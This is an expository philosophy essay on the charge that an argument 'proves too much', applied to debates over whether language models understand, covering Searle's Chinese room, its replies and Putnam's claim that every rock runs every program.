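# When an argument proves too much: machine understanding and the comparison with the human brain

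## What it means to say that an argument proves too much

An argument proves too much when the same reasoning, applied to another case, would establish something plainly false. The charge is centuries old, and people on both sides of the debate over whether machines understand anything now make it. Suppose a sceptic says of a computer, "It is only parts passing signals, so it cannot understand." A friend could say the same of the sceptic's brain, which is also only parts passing signals. If that is a good reason to deny that the computer understands, it is an equally good reason to deny that the sceptic does.

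Sceptics also use this objection against arguments that machines understand. When someone argues that a computer understands because it takes in information, processes it and gives a result, a sceptic can answer, as the philosopher John Searle did, that a stomach does much the same.

### The form of the objection

Call the argument under attack the target argument, and the other case, here the brain, the parallel case. The proves-too-much objection is the complaint that the target argument's reasoning yields a known falsehood when someone applies it to the parallel case. In the exchange above the target argument runs:

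1. Nothing that has property P understands.
2. The machine has P.
3. So the machine does not understand.

P stands for whatever feature the sceptic has picked out, such as consisting of cells that pass signals, or having learned only to predict the next word. The friend keeps line 1 but replaces "the machine" with "the brain" in line 2, so the conclusion becomes that the brain does not understand. But people do understand, and they do it with their brains, so either line 1 is false or the brain does not have P. If the brain clearly has P, line 1 is false and the argument against the machine fails.

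The classic example is Gaunilo's eleventh-century reply to Anselm, *In Behalf of the Fool*. Anselm had argued that God is by definition the greatest conceivable being. Even a person who doubts that God exists understands this description, and so has the being "in his understanding". But existing in reality as well is greater than existing in the understanding alone. If the greatest conceivable being existed only in the understanding, we could conceive of something greater, which is a contradiction. Anselm concluded that God exists in reality.

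Gaunilo, a monk of Marmoutier, replied with a parallel argument about an island. Suppose someone describes a lost island more excellent than every other land. The hearer understands the description, so the island exists in his understanding. But it is more excellent to exist in reality too, so the island must really exist, since otherwise any real land would be more excellent. Gaunilo wrote that he would not know who was the greater fool, himself for accepting such a proof or the man who offered it.

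If Gaunilo's parallel holds, Anselm's argument must go wrong somewhere, but, as *Gaunilo's reply to Anselm* points out, we don't learn where. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* repeats Bertrand Russell's observation that it is much easier to become convinced that such arguments are no good than to say exactly what is wrong with them. The island also does not show that God does not exist, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Similarly, the friend in the opening exchange has removed one reason for thinking that the computer does not understand, but he has given no reason to think that it does.

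The objection is also attractive because it lets people skip the search for the fault. Scott Alexander's 2013 essay *Proving Too Much*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, recommends it as a way to reject in seconds arguments that would take hours to untangle. His opening example is the claim that nobody can be an atheist because nobody can disprove God, reasoning that would also rule out disbelief in Bigfoot. One reader complained that the honest answer to the charge is often a subtle distinction between the two cases, which an audience will mistake for an excuse. Another noted that the objection always relies on an analogy between the cases, so a person who asserts the analogy without defending it may be assuming what is in dispute. This second complaint seems to me more serious, and most of the work in the disputes about machines is in answering it.

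### Three readings of the charge

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi found that most writing on the charge that an argument proves too much dates from the nineteenth century and treats the charge as a simple reduction to absurdity. In *On Proving Too Much*, Mizrahi argues that a person who makes the charge may mean any of three things.

- **The target argument has a false premise.** Assume that its reasoning is valid, meaning that true premises would guarantee a true conclusion. The parallel argument has the same form, so it is valid too. Its conclusion is obviously false, so one of its premises is false, and Mizrahi infers that the target argument has a false premise as well.
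- **The target argument is invalid.** Assume instead that the premises are true in both arguments. The parallel argument then leads from true premises to a false conclusion, so the form of reasoning is bad wherever it occurs.
- **The target argument is inconclusive.** Its premises offer some support, short of proof. The parallel argument offers the same kind of support for something implausible, so support of that kind does not settle the matter.

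The remark about cells is open to any of these charges, depending on what the sceptic left unsaid. If he assumed that nothing made of signalling cells understands, the brain is a counterexample. If he meant that the computer does not understand because it is nothing but cells and no single cell understands, both premises look just as true of a brain, so the error is in the step from the parts to the whole. If he meant only that signalling cells make understanding unlikely, the brain weakens his case without refuting it.

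Mizrahi's outline omits the condition that a false premise in the parallel argument damages the target argument only if the two share that premise. Both arguments use the premise "nothing with P understands", but only the parallel argument uses "the brain has P". A sceptic who can show that the brain lacks P therefore keeps his argument intact, and many replies to the objection try to show this.

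### Language models and the word "understanding"

Today the machine in question is usually a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe how one works. The program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The program turns each token into a list of numbers, and a stack of layers adjusts each list based on the surrounding text. For example, the numbers for "bat" may lose their animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The program then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

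The rules for these adjustments come from training rather than being written by hand. An automatic procedure tunes billions of numerical settings to improve the model's predictions of the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers usually then train the model further on examples of following instructions, on human ratings of its answers and on working through problems step by step.

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, surveyed the dispute over these models when GPT-3 and Google's PaLM were among the strongest. One camp held that the models truly understood language and could reason in a general way, though not yet at a human level. The other held that training on text had taught them the form of language without its meaning, because they had no experience of the world. A model could use the word "tickle", for instance,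 but had never felt a tickle. Mitchell and Krakauer also report a 2022 poll of 480 researchers in language processing, of whom 51% agreed and 49% disagreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". The question concerned what was possible in principle, so the result is weak evidence of what those researchers thought of the models that existed then.

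The models have changed a great deal since then, but a textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still describes the field as deeply divided. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) add a third camp to the usual two, people who think the question doesn't matter as long as the outputs are good. They reject that view, arguing that a doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis of an unusual case needs to know whether the model has grasped the disease or is repeating medical language. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists several of the sceptics' arguments: poor transfer from one task to another, the lack of a body and a social life, and the danger of inferring understanding from fluency alone.

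Part of the trouble is that the parties mean different things by the word. Three senses matter most.

*Grasp of meaning* is knowing what words are about. It is the sense at issue in the example of the tickle.

*Reliable competence* is the ability to get things right across a subject. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) adopts this sense and defines understanding in terms of answering questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives an example of the skill. If a model reads that a colleague is "always on time", and nothing else about them, it can infer that the writer may not think highly of them.

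*An inner state of the kind people have* is more demanding. Mitchell and Krakauer tie humanlike understanding to concepts, by which they mean internal models of things, situations and oneself that include knowledge of causes.

Some accounts fall between these. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), some theorists require an internal model of the world that supports abstraction and causal reasoning, while others think that the structure of a language model's internal representations may already give it some form of meaning. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) sets a deliberately minimal standard and finds that current systems often meet it, but that their understanding is "fractured" and little of it is fully general.

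### Ways of answering

A person can answer the objection by breaking the parity, which means naming a relevant difference between the original case and the parallel case. Anselm did this when he argued that we can conceive of the non-existence of anything that has a beginning or, like an island, consists of parts, but not of the greatest conceivable being. He promised that if anyone found something else that his reasoning fitted, he would "give him his lost island, not to be lost again". Piippo (2009), in *philosophy of religion websites*, quotes a more recent version of the reply, in which the qualities that make an island great have no maximum, so the phrase "greatest conceivable island" describes nothing. Anselm's own answer is still disputed. The encyclopedia entry *Gaunilo (fl. 11th century)* cites the philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff, who thought that Anselm had felt the force of the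 criticism and responded with "bluster".

The difference between brains and machines has to be real, and it has to bear on understanding. Brains are wet and computers are dry, but anyone who relies on that contrast must explain why wetness matters. *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) offers a more promising difference, that human brains contain abstract representations of concepts and their relations, while language models evidently do not. This difference would clearly matter, but the claim about the models is weak. Keller and Eisenmann review studies in which some artificial neurons respond to specific concepts, and in which models carry out symbolic reasoning in several internal steps. A sceptic may still deny that these amount to concepts in the full sense, but now has to argue for that rather than call the absence of concepts evident.

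Queloz and Beckmann give a subtler reason to treat language models and brains differently. They argue that a language model's output comes from many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality, so success at one task is a poor guide to success at the next. They anticipate the reply that the brain is also a collection of mechanisms, and they accept it. But they say that in people, the abilities that go with understanding, such as explaining, predicting and diagnosing, reliably occur together whatever the underlying mechanisms, while in language models they do so less reliably. In effect, the property P has changed from "consists of many mechanisms" to "has abilities that don't reliably occur together". The new argument avoids the old objection, but it needs its own evidence about how reliably these abilities occur together in language models.

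Another response is to accept the conclusion that was supposed to be absurd. Mizrahi quotes a logic book of 1857 in which an argument proves too much if it also establishes points that *neither* disputant admits, so the objection has no force against someone who does admit them. How hard the conclusion is to accept depends on the sense of "understanding". Someone who equates understanding with reliable competence can easily accept that a large enough lookup table, a program that finds every reply in a stored list, understands. This is very hard to accept for someone who means an inner state like ours. In any of the three senses, it is hard to deny that people understand.

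Finally, a person can stop claiming that a consideration proves the conclusion and offer it as evidence instead. A reader of Alexander's essay imagined a father who calls his daughter's boyfriend a bad influence because he is a criminal, and a daughter who answers that Martin Luther King was a criminal too. Another reader pointed out that if bad influences are more common among criminals than among people in general, the boyfriend's record is still some evidence against him. A single exception such as King disproves the claim that all criminals are bad influences but barely weakens the claim that they are more likely to be.

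### The objection as a test of evidence

A similar objection applies to arguments of this weaker kind. Pima Open's *Analogical Reasoning*, a textbook chapter, notes that critics can refute inductive arguments by analogy too, though the standard is no longer validity and an argument's content matters more than its form. The standard can be made exact with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a system understands, divided by its probability if the system does not. A ratio above 1 favours understanding, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 gives no reason to change one's opinion.

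Suppose someone gives a system a 0.2 probability of understanding before seeing its test result. The probability of a good result is 0.9 whether or not the system understands. The chance that it understands and does well is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the chance that it does not understand and does well is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. After a good result, the probability that it understands is therefore 0.18 / 0.90 = 0.2, the same as before. If a system without understanding had only a 0.3 probability of doing well, the 0.72 would drop to 0.24, and a good result would raise the probability of understanding to 0.18 / 0.42, or about 0.43. The last row of the table reverses the probabilities, as a sceptic might for a feature that is more common among systems that do not understand.

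| Probability of the evidence if the system understands | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of understanding, starting from 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | about 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1/3 | about 0.08 |

The numbers are invented, but they show which estimates a parallel case can change. Human brains are relevant to the first column. If every brain consists of cells passing signals, that feature is not at all improbable in a system that understands, so it cannot count for much against a machine. The second column requires a baseline, a system known to lack understanding that takes the same test. If the baseline also does well, the test does not distinguish between the two kinds of system.

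Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test result that researchers later found to be weak evidence of understanding. BERT, an early language model, scored close to human level on a test that presents a short argument and asks which of two statements fits it. One research group then noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer. When the group altered the test to remove these cues, BERT's score fell to roughly that of random guessing. A system that relied on cue words was therefore about as likely to get the original score as one that followed the arguments. A person's score on the same test may be stronger evidence of understanding because, as Mitchell and Krakauer note, people usually do not notice such correlations. The same result can therefore have a high likelihood ratio for a person and a ratio near 1 for a machine.

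## Searle's Chinese room and the charges made on both sides

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In a typical story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People asked whether the man ate the hamburger say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained a general description, or "script", of what happens in restaurants. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story and explained how people understand stories. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, named this view "strong AI" and tried to refute it with a thought experiment, the Chinese room.

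### The room and its conclusion

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. The second batch comes with rules in English for matching it to the first by the shapes of the characters. The third comes with more English rules, which tell him what characters to hand back in response to what shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, the characters he returns "answers" and the English rules "the program". Searle gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that his answers look just like a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, and he answers these questions in the ordinary way. To an outsider his answers in the two languages look equally good, but Searle understands only the English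 stories.

A computer running the same program has nothing beyond the same rules and characters to help it with Chinese, so Searle concludes that Schank's computer understands nothing. By "understanding" he means grasp of meaning, such as knowing that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. He grants that understanding comes in degrees, since he understands French better than German, but he says the computer has none. In later work he tied grasp of meaning to consciousness, and so required an inner state of the kind people have.

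The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The Chinese room is itself a proves-too-much objection. If running the right program were enough for a machine to understand Chinese, then a man who ran the same program would understand Chinese too, but he can tell that he doesn't.

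Searle concludes that running a program is never by itself sufficient for understanding. This leaves room for machines that think, and he says that machines obviously can, because "We are precisely such machines". He allows that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think, and that Martians might think with brains made of some other material. He also accepts that a digital computer can think if the term covers anything describable as running a program, since brains fit that description too. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, adds that his opponents believe a computer with the right program must be thinking, not just that it might be, because they hold that there is nothing more to thinking than running the program. A single system that runs the program without understanding would refute them.

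### The man and the system

The most common answer, the systems reply, is that Searle looks for understanding in the man when it belongs to the whole system. The man is only one part of that system, which also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of characters. People who give this reply agree that the man himself understands no Chinese.

Searle responds by having the man memorise the rules and the characters, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand it either, since it is just a part of him.

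That inference proves too much, because it assumes that if a person can't do something, no part of the person does it. The philosopher Jack Copeland, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that modules in our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball. Most people who can catch a ball could not solve a tensor equation themselves. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in his *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1990), compared the man who has memorised the rules to a computer running an interpreter, a program that carries out the instructions of another program. In that comparison, what is true of the interpreter need not be true of the program it carries out.

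David Cole, another philosopher in the encyclopedia's survey, imagines someone asking the room in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers will not be Searle's, since they will not reflect his memories or opinions and he won't know what they are. So if anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is someone other than Searle, and his ignorance of the language is no evidence against there being such a person. However, Cole's argument gives no reason to think that such a person exists.

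Searle had a sharper exchange with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had edited the anthology *The Mind's I* with Douglas Hofstadter. In an unfavourable review of the book, Searle complained, among other things, that the editors had misquoted his "bits of paper" as "a few slips of paper". In a letter to The New York Review of Books in June 1982, Dennett apologised for the mistake but said that the phrase was misleading in either form, because a program that could pass for a Chinese speaker would be enormous. "A person and bits of paper" sounds much like a person alone, he argued, while "a person and the Library of Congress with its staff" sounds like something that might have powers of its own.

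Dennett's main point was that understanding can exist at the level of the whole person even if no part of the person understands. He had once said that he understands English but his brain does not, and Searle had answered that this was like saying that a person digests pizza but the stomach doesn't. Dennett told him to try "enjoy" instead of "digest", since people enjoy pizza even though no part of them does.

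Searle replied that he had never argued from the parts to the whole. He objected that the system, even one as big as the Library of Congress, can no more attach meanings to the characters than the man can. This is a better argument than the one about memorising, but it gives up the thought experiment's main advantage, which is that the man can tell us he doesn't understand Chinese. Nobody can tell us this for the system, which would presumably say that it understood if someone asked it in Chinese. Searle is right to give that answer no weight, because the rules would produce it whether or not the system understood. But he now needs some other reason to think that the system attaches no meaning to its symbols.

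### The stomach

Searle also turns the tables. He asks why anyone should credit the system with understanding in the first place, and can find only one ground, that it has a certain sort of input and output with a program in between. He thinks this would also make minds of our organs:

1. A system understands if it takes in something, runs a program on it and gives something out.
2. The stomach takes in something and gives something out, and at some level of description it runs any number of programs.
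3. So the stomach understands.

The same would go for the heart and the liver. Searle rejects the obvious answer that the room processes information while the stomach processes food, because the man finds no more information in the Chinese characters than in a meal. Searle says the information is "solely in the eyes of the programmers and the interpreters", who could also treat the input and output of the man's digestive organs as information.

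One response is to accept a consequence of this kind. Searle quotes McCarthy, who wrote in 1979 that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. This is harmless if "belief" is used loosely enough. But Searle was arguing with people who, like the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, claimed that computers have exactly the kind of cognition people have. He answers that the study of the mind starts from facts such as people having beliefs and thermostats not having them, and that a theory that implies minds are everywhere cannot explain what makes minds different from livers.

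Most defenders of the systems reply instead break the parity, because they never held line 1. Searle himself defines strong AI as a claim about the *right* program with the right inputs and outputs, and there is no reason to think that a stomach runs that program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Georges Rey's account of a "modest mind", which gives some idea of what the right organisation might include. Such a mind perceives, makes deductive and inductive inferences, decides what to do based on its goals and its picture of the world, and translates between a natural language and its own internal representations. Rey does not think that every system with the right conversational behaviour would have this organisation.

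Ned Block, John Haugeland and David Chalmers later added another requirement. For a system to run a program, its states must cause one another, and a different input would have to lead to a different, equally appropriate result. A series of states that somebody could label as the program's steps is not enough. In Schank's story, if the hamburger is delicious and the man leaves a large tip, the program's answer changes from no to yes. Someone with a clever enough code might interpret an afternoon's digestion as the answer "no", but the code would also have to give the right answer when the story changed, and nothing about how stomachs work makes that likely.

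Searle took the point about interpretation further in 1990. In his example, the man in the room gets bored and decides to treat the characters as moves in a chess game. A woman looking in at the window reads the same shuffling as stock-market predictions. Searle thinks the symbols alone don't determine whether they are about hamburgers, chess or shares, because anyone can assign them any meaning.

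This is a real difficulty for anyone who thinks the room grasps meaning, but it doesn't make the comparison with the stomach work. Reading the characters as chess moves changes what they stand for but not which characters lead to which others, and the defenders rely on those connections. So the stomach comparison refutes the argument that any input, output and program are enough for understanding, but it doesn't count against the claim that a particular organisation is enough.

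The chess example may also prove too much. An observer could read the firing of neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain as a game of chess, and her thoughts would still be about hamburgers. Searle agrees. He thinks a brain has something besides its pattern of activity that gives its states their meaning, and his critics wanted to know what it was.

### A program that copies a brain

The brain simulator reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley and MIT, supposes a program that simulates every neuron firing, at every synapse, in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is listening to a story and answering questions about it. Unlike Schank's program, it contains no scripts about restaurants. The reply's proponents said that such a machine must surely understand the story, and asked whether Searle could deny this without also denying that the Chinese speaker understood it.

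Searle first remarks that this is an odd thing for a believer in strong AI to say, since the theory's attraction was that we could understand the mind without studying the brain. He then has the man in the room operate a huge set of water pipes with valves. When the man receives Chinese characters, he looks up, in English, which valves to open and close. Each connection corresponds to a synapse in the speaker's brain, and after he has turned all the right taps, the Chinese answers come out at the other end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. To anyone who thinks that the man and the pipes together understand it, he replies that the man could work through all the "neuron firings" in his imagination. Searle objects that the program copies only the form of the brain's activity and leaves out its causal powers, meaning whatever enables brains to produce mental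 states.

The brain simulator reply fails as an objection to Searle's exact conclusion, which is that nothing understands *solely* because it runs a program. Searle admits that brains run programs, so the brain would be a counterexample to the broader claim that nothing that runs a program understands. It isn't a counterexample to his claim, because a brain may have something more than a program. He can give the same answer to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kurzweil argued that Searle's reasoning would show that human brains don't understand either, since they work by manipulating neurotransmitter concentrations that are meaningless in themselves.

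Searle goes further than this conclusion when he says that the pipes do not understand. For this he needs to know that they lack something the brain has, and the example gives him little help. As the encyclopedia notes, he can no longer rely on the man's ignorance of Chinese, because the man is now just turning taps. He is left with the impression that plumbing doesn't understand anything. Leibniz appealed to a similar impression when he imagined walking around inside a thinking machine as large as a mill and finding parts pushing one another, but nothing to explain a perception. Someone walking around inside an equally large brain, though, would find only squirts of chemicals, so the impression is no better as evidence against the pipes than as evidence against the brain.

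Searle's argument therefore depends on causal powers. He supports it with cases in which a simulation doesn't do what the real thing does. A simulated fire burns nothing down, and nobody can digest a pizza by running a program that simulates digestion. He also gives the example of thirst, whose chemistry scientists partly understand. A peptide called angiotensin II acts on the hypothalamus, a region of the brain, and sets off neuron firings that cause certain kinds of thirst. From the premise that brains cause minds, he infers that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equivalent to a brain's, much as an electric engine needs enough power to drive a car as fast as a petrol engine can.

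This is hard to deny, but Searle concedes that it explains nothing about the mechanism. Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers who drew heavily on neuroscience, replied to him in the same issue of *Scientific American*. *Could a Machine Think?* (Churchland and Churchland, 1990) points out that brains also have the power to smell bad when they rot and to turn yellow with a certain stain. Nobody thinks an artificial mind must share those powers, any more than an aeroplane must lay eggs. Searle presumably means the powers relevant to thought, but he and his opponents were arguing about which powers those are. He names angiotensin as a specific cause of thirst, but nothing comparable for understanding a sentence.

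Other cases make it harder to say where the difference could lie. In his review of *The Mind's I* in The New York Review of Books in April 1982, Searle considered a Chinese-speaking woman whose neurons have lost their connections. A lightning-fast demon in her head makes all the connections in the right order. Searle thought it obvious that she would understand Chinese if the demon fully restored her brain's powers. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had proposed a related case in 1980, in which a person's neurons are replaced, one by one, with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. He wrote that such a person would probably go on speaking as before but would eventually "stop meaning anything by it". If Searle holds that the woman with the demon understands Chinese but a woman with the chips would not, he must hold that something inside a neuron matters to understanding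 even though it makes no difference to the signals the neuron sends. That may be true, but "causal powers" then names an unknown difference, and Searle has only asserted that it exists.

Dennett made much the same complaint in his letter to The New York Review of Books. He distinguished a brain's "control powers", its ability to run a body in all its activities, from whatever further powers Searle had in mind. Searle had admitted in conversation that even a contraption of beer cans, sped up and properly connected, could in principle have all the control powers of a human brain. Dennett asked where the physical effects of the other powers would show up, if not in anything the person did or said. Searle answered that consciousness is a feature of the brain as liquidity is a feature of water, and that two systems can produce the same effects in different ways, just as a steam locomotive and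 an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed.

The locomotives show that equal performance doesn't guarantee the same inner workings. But an engineer can open them up, find a boiler in one and a motor in the other, and explain why the boiler makes one a steam engine. Searle could not open up a brain and point to what makes it understand, beyond the organisation that the beer cans would share. Dennett said he didn't believe in such powers, but he had not shown that there was nothing else to find. He accepted that a creature with the right kind of artificial brain would have a mind, which Searle took as an admission that beer cans could be thirsty. Searle regarded this as a reduction to absurdity, while a functionalist would see it as a strange consequence that the theory has always had.

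Dennett also challenged the comparison with fires and digestion. He said that a computer running an oil refinery actually controls the refinery rather than simulating control of it. Hofstadter and Dennett had asked whether mentality is like milk or like a song. If it is like milk, simulating the process that makes it won't produce any, but if it is like a song, a machine can produce the real thing from quite different materials. Searle's examples are all like milk, and the dispute is about whether understanding is too.

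### The luminous room

By 1990 Searle had put his argument in the more general terms of *syntax*, the shapes of symbols and the rules for arranging them, and *semantics*, what the symbols mean. Churchland and Churchland compared it with an argument of their own that had the same form and might have impressed people in the 1860s, when James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves.

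| | Searle's argument | The parallel argument |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Computer programs are formal (syntactic). | Electricity and magnetism are forces. |
| Premise 2 | Human minds have mental contents (semantics). | The essential property of light is luminance. |
| Premise 3 | Syntax alone neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it. | Forces alone neither constitute luminance nor suffice for it. |
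| Conclusion | Programs alone neither constitute minds nor suffice for them. | Electricity and magnetism neither constitute light nor suffice for it. |

To support the third premise, Maxwell's critic imagines a man in a dark room who pumps a magnet up and down. Under Maxwell's theory, this produces electromagnetic waves and should fill the room with light, but the room is pitch black. Maxwell could object that the man's hand moves too slowly, by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>. The critic would reply that speed is irrelevant, since by Maxwell's theory the room already contains everything essential to light. Maxwell could then accept the consequence and say, correctly, that the room *is* full of light, of a kind too feeble for human eyes, but his audience would laugh at him.

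The parallel argument has a false conclusion, so something in it is wrong, and Churchland and Churchland blame premise 3. This doesn't make Searle's own premise 3 false, since his concerns syntax and not forces, but it weakens the support for it. In both cases someone pictures a mechanism, sees no sign of the thing in question and decides that it can't be there. The magnet shows how badly this method can fail when people don't yet know what the thing consists of. In Mizrahi's terms, the charge is that Searle's argument is inconclusive. Churchland and Churchland also say that it begs the question, because premise 3 carries "90 percent of the weight" of a conclusion that it almost repeats.

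Churchland and Churchland agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese. They expected little from programs that apply rules to symbols, because such programs had done badly at tasks that brains do quickly, like recognising objects. They had more hope for neural networks, in which many simple units work at once, as neurons do. Searle tried to extend his argument to these networks with a "Chinese gym" full of English speakers acting as the units. No one in the gym understands Chinese, and he saw no way for the whole gym to learn it. Churchland and Churchland replied that no neuron in a brain understands English either, and that a fair model of a brain, with a person for each neuron and a child for each connection, would need the populations of more than 10,000 earths. Searle granted that something so large might have new mental features, but he said they would not come from computation,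 because one man working step by step could compute everything the gym computes. This reply relies again on the man in the original room, and his ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether the system he belongs to understands it.

Searle argues that the luminous room is not a parallel case. The physics of light is "a causal story right down to the ground", he writes, whereas formal symbols have no causal powers except to bring about the next step when the program runs. In his view, if his critics mean syntax in the abstract, it can't cause anything, and the comparison with electromagnetism fails. If they mean the hardware, it can cause things, but then they have abandoned strong AI, which treats the hardware as irrelevant. To the charge of begging the question, he replies that premise 3 is a logical truth, and he offers the chess players and stock-market forecasters as proof that denying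 it leads to nonsense.

The difference Searle names is real, but it doesn't separate light from a running computer. A program on a shelf does nothing, and no one ever claimed that it understands. A running computer is a physical system whose states cause one another. Chalmers made this point with a parody, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats. Recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. Searle's choice leaves out the causal organisation that every computer running the program must have, whatever its material, and this organisation is what functionalists care about. They say that it doesn't matter which hardware has it, but that still requires some hardware.

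Searle's argument depends on what he means by "syntax". If he means abstract symbols, premise 3 is as secure as he says, but the conclusion applies only to programs that nobody is running. If he includes the causal organisation of a running machine, premise 3 is the claim that he and the functionalists dispute, not a logical truth, and the luminous room objection stands.

Physicists identified light as an electromagnetic wave by finding that such waves behave as light does in every respect. No one has a comparable list of behaviors for identifying understanding. A functionalist might list conversation, inference and sensible action, but Searle would reply that the room was meant to show that a system could do all of these without understanding anything. The functionalist's answer also assumes that there is a fact about which program, if any, a physical object is running. Searle came to deny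 this in the 1990s, arguing that under some interpretation even the molecules in a wall are running a word processor.

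## Whether every rock runs every program

The wall that runs a word processor belongs to a wider charge against functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system's states are causally organised and not on what it is made of. Many functionalists think of this organisation as a program. The charge against them runs:

1. Anything that runs the right program has a mind.
2. Every ordinary physical object runs every program.
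3. So every ordinary physical object has a mind, and has every mind that a program can produce.

If this is right, a rock understands Chinese as well as any native speaker. "Understanding" here means the kind of inner state people have, since the theory being criticized is about minds in general.

Functionalists had made line 2 hard to deny, even though it sounds like the weak point. Some of them readily described computers made of cats, mice and cheese, or of pigeons trained to peck. They were also vague about what it takes to run a program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) describes an early and influential answer that grew out of Hilary Putnam's work in the 1960s. On this account, running a program requires only a mapping from the object's physical states to the program's states, such that the changes in one mirror the changes in the other.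 *Computation in Context* (2024) explains that this definition is appealing because it uses a well-understood mathematical idea and fits many kinds of computer. The problem is that such mappings are very easy to find.

### Putnam's construction

The philosopher Ian Hinckfuss had already suggested that a pail of water contains so much microscopic activity that it might, by chance, briefly run a human being's program. Putnam's argument did not depend on chance. He had been a leading functionalist, but he gave up the theory in *Representation and Reality* (1988), whose appendix offers a proof that every ordinary object runs every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which.

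Suppose a machine has two states, A and B, and no inputs. Each state leads to the other, so the machine alternates between them. Suppose also that a rock is warming in the morning sun, and that we divide four minutes of its history into four successive states. The temperatures are invented, and each state really includes the condition of every particle in the rock.

| Minute | Rock's state | Temperature at the start | Group |
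|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | s1 | 15.0 °C | A |
| 9:01 | s2 | 15.1 °C | B |
| 9:02 | s3 | 15.2 °C | A |
| 9:03 | s4 | 15.3 °C | B |

If "A" means "s1 or s3" and "B" means "s2 or s4", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the machine does. Putnam argues that an ordinary object never returns to exactly the same total state while radiation and gravity from outside keep acting on it, so no state falls into both groups.

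We can use the same four minutes for other machines. If a machine goes through A, B, C, A, we put s1 and s4 in group A, s2 in group B, and s3 in group C. For a longer run, we divide the time into shorter intervals. A simulation of someone's brain, considered as a sequence of states, is a very long run, so the rock goes through that too.

Putnam made a weaker claim about programs that respond to inputs, as most do. An object's inputs and outputs can't be whatever we like, so a rock does not count as printing letters. But he argued that any object with the right inputs and outputs runs every automaton with those inputs and outputs, whatever goes on inside. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, shows how odd this is with two machines. One answers zero to every number. The other works out whether the number is prime, then answers zero either way. On Putnam's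 argument, anything that runs the simple machine also runs the complicated one. Functionalism would then collapse into a view its supporters thought they had improved on, behaviourism, which holds that having a mind is only a matter of being disposed to behave in certain ways.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle made the claim about the wall in much less detail. He said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same formal structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall is running any program, including any that the brain runs.

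### What the rock would have done

Chalmers objects that the rock doesn't follow the program's rule. "A leads to B" must hold whenever the system is in A, however it got there, and the rock's history satisfies it only on one particular morning. A reader might also object that the groups are contrived, since s1 and s3 have nothing in common except the letter we gave them. Chalmers doesn't rely on this because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would exclude such groups, and the line has to be objective if having a mind is an objective matter.

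If a cloud had covered the sun at 9:01, the rock might have gone from s1 into a state that belongs to neither group. Putnam argued that s1 does determine what comes next, because an all-knowing being could calculate it. But that being also knows everything that will reach the rock from outside during the following minutes. Chalmers says this information is illegitimate, because the rock's state in one minute is supposed to determine its state in the next by itself.

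Another problem is that Putnam's method matches nothing in the rock to states the machine never enters. Suppose the machine has two further states, C and D, each of which leads to the other. A machine that starts in A never reaches them, but the rules for them are still part of the machine. The rock reproduces only a *trace*, the sequence of states in a single run, and many different machines could produce the same trace.

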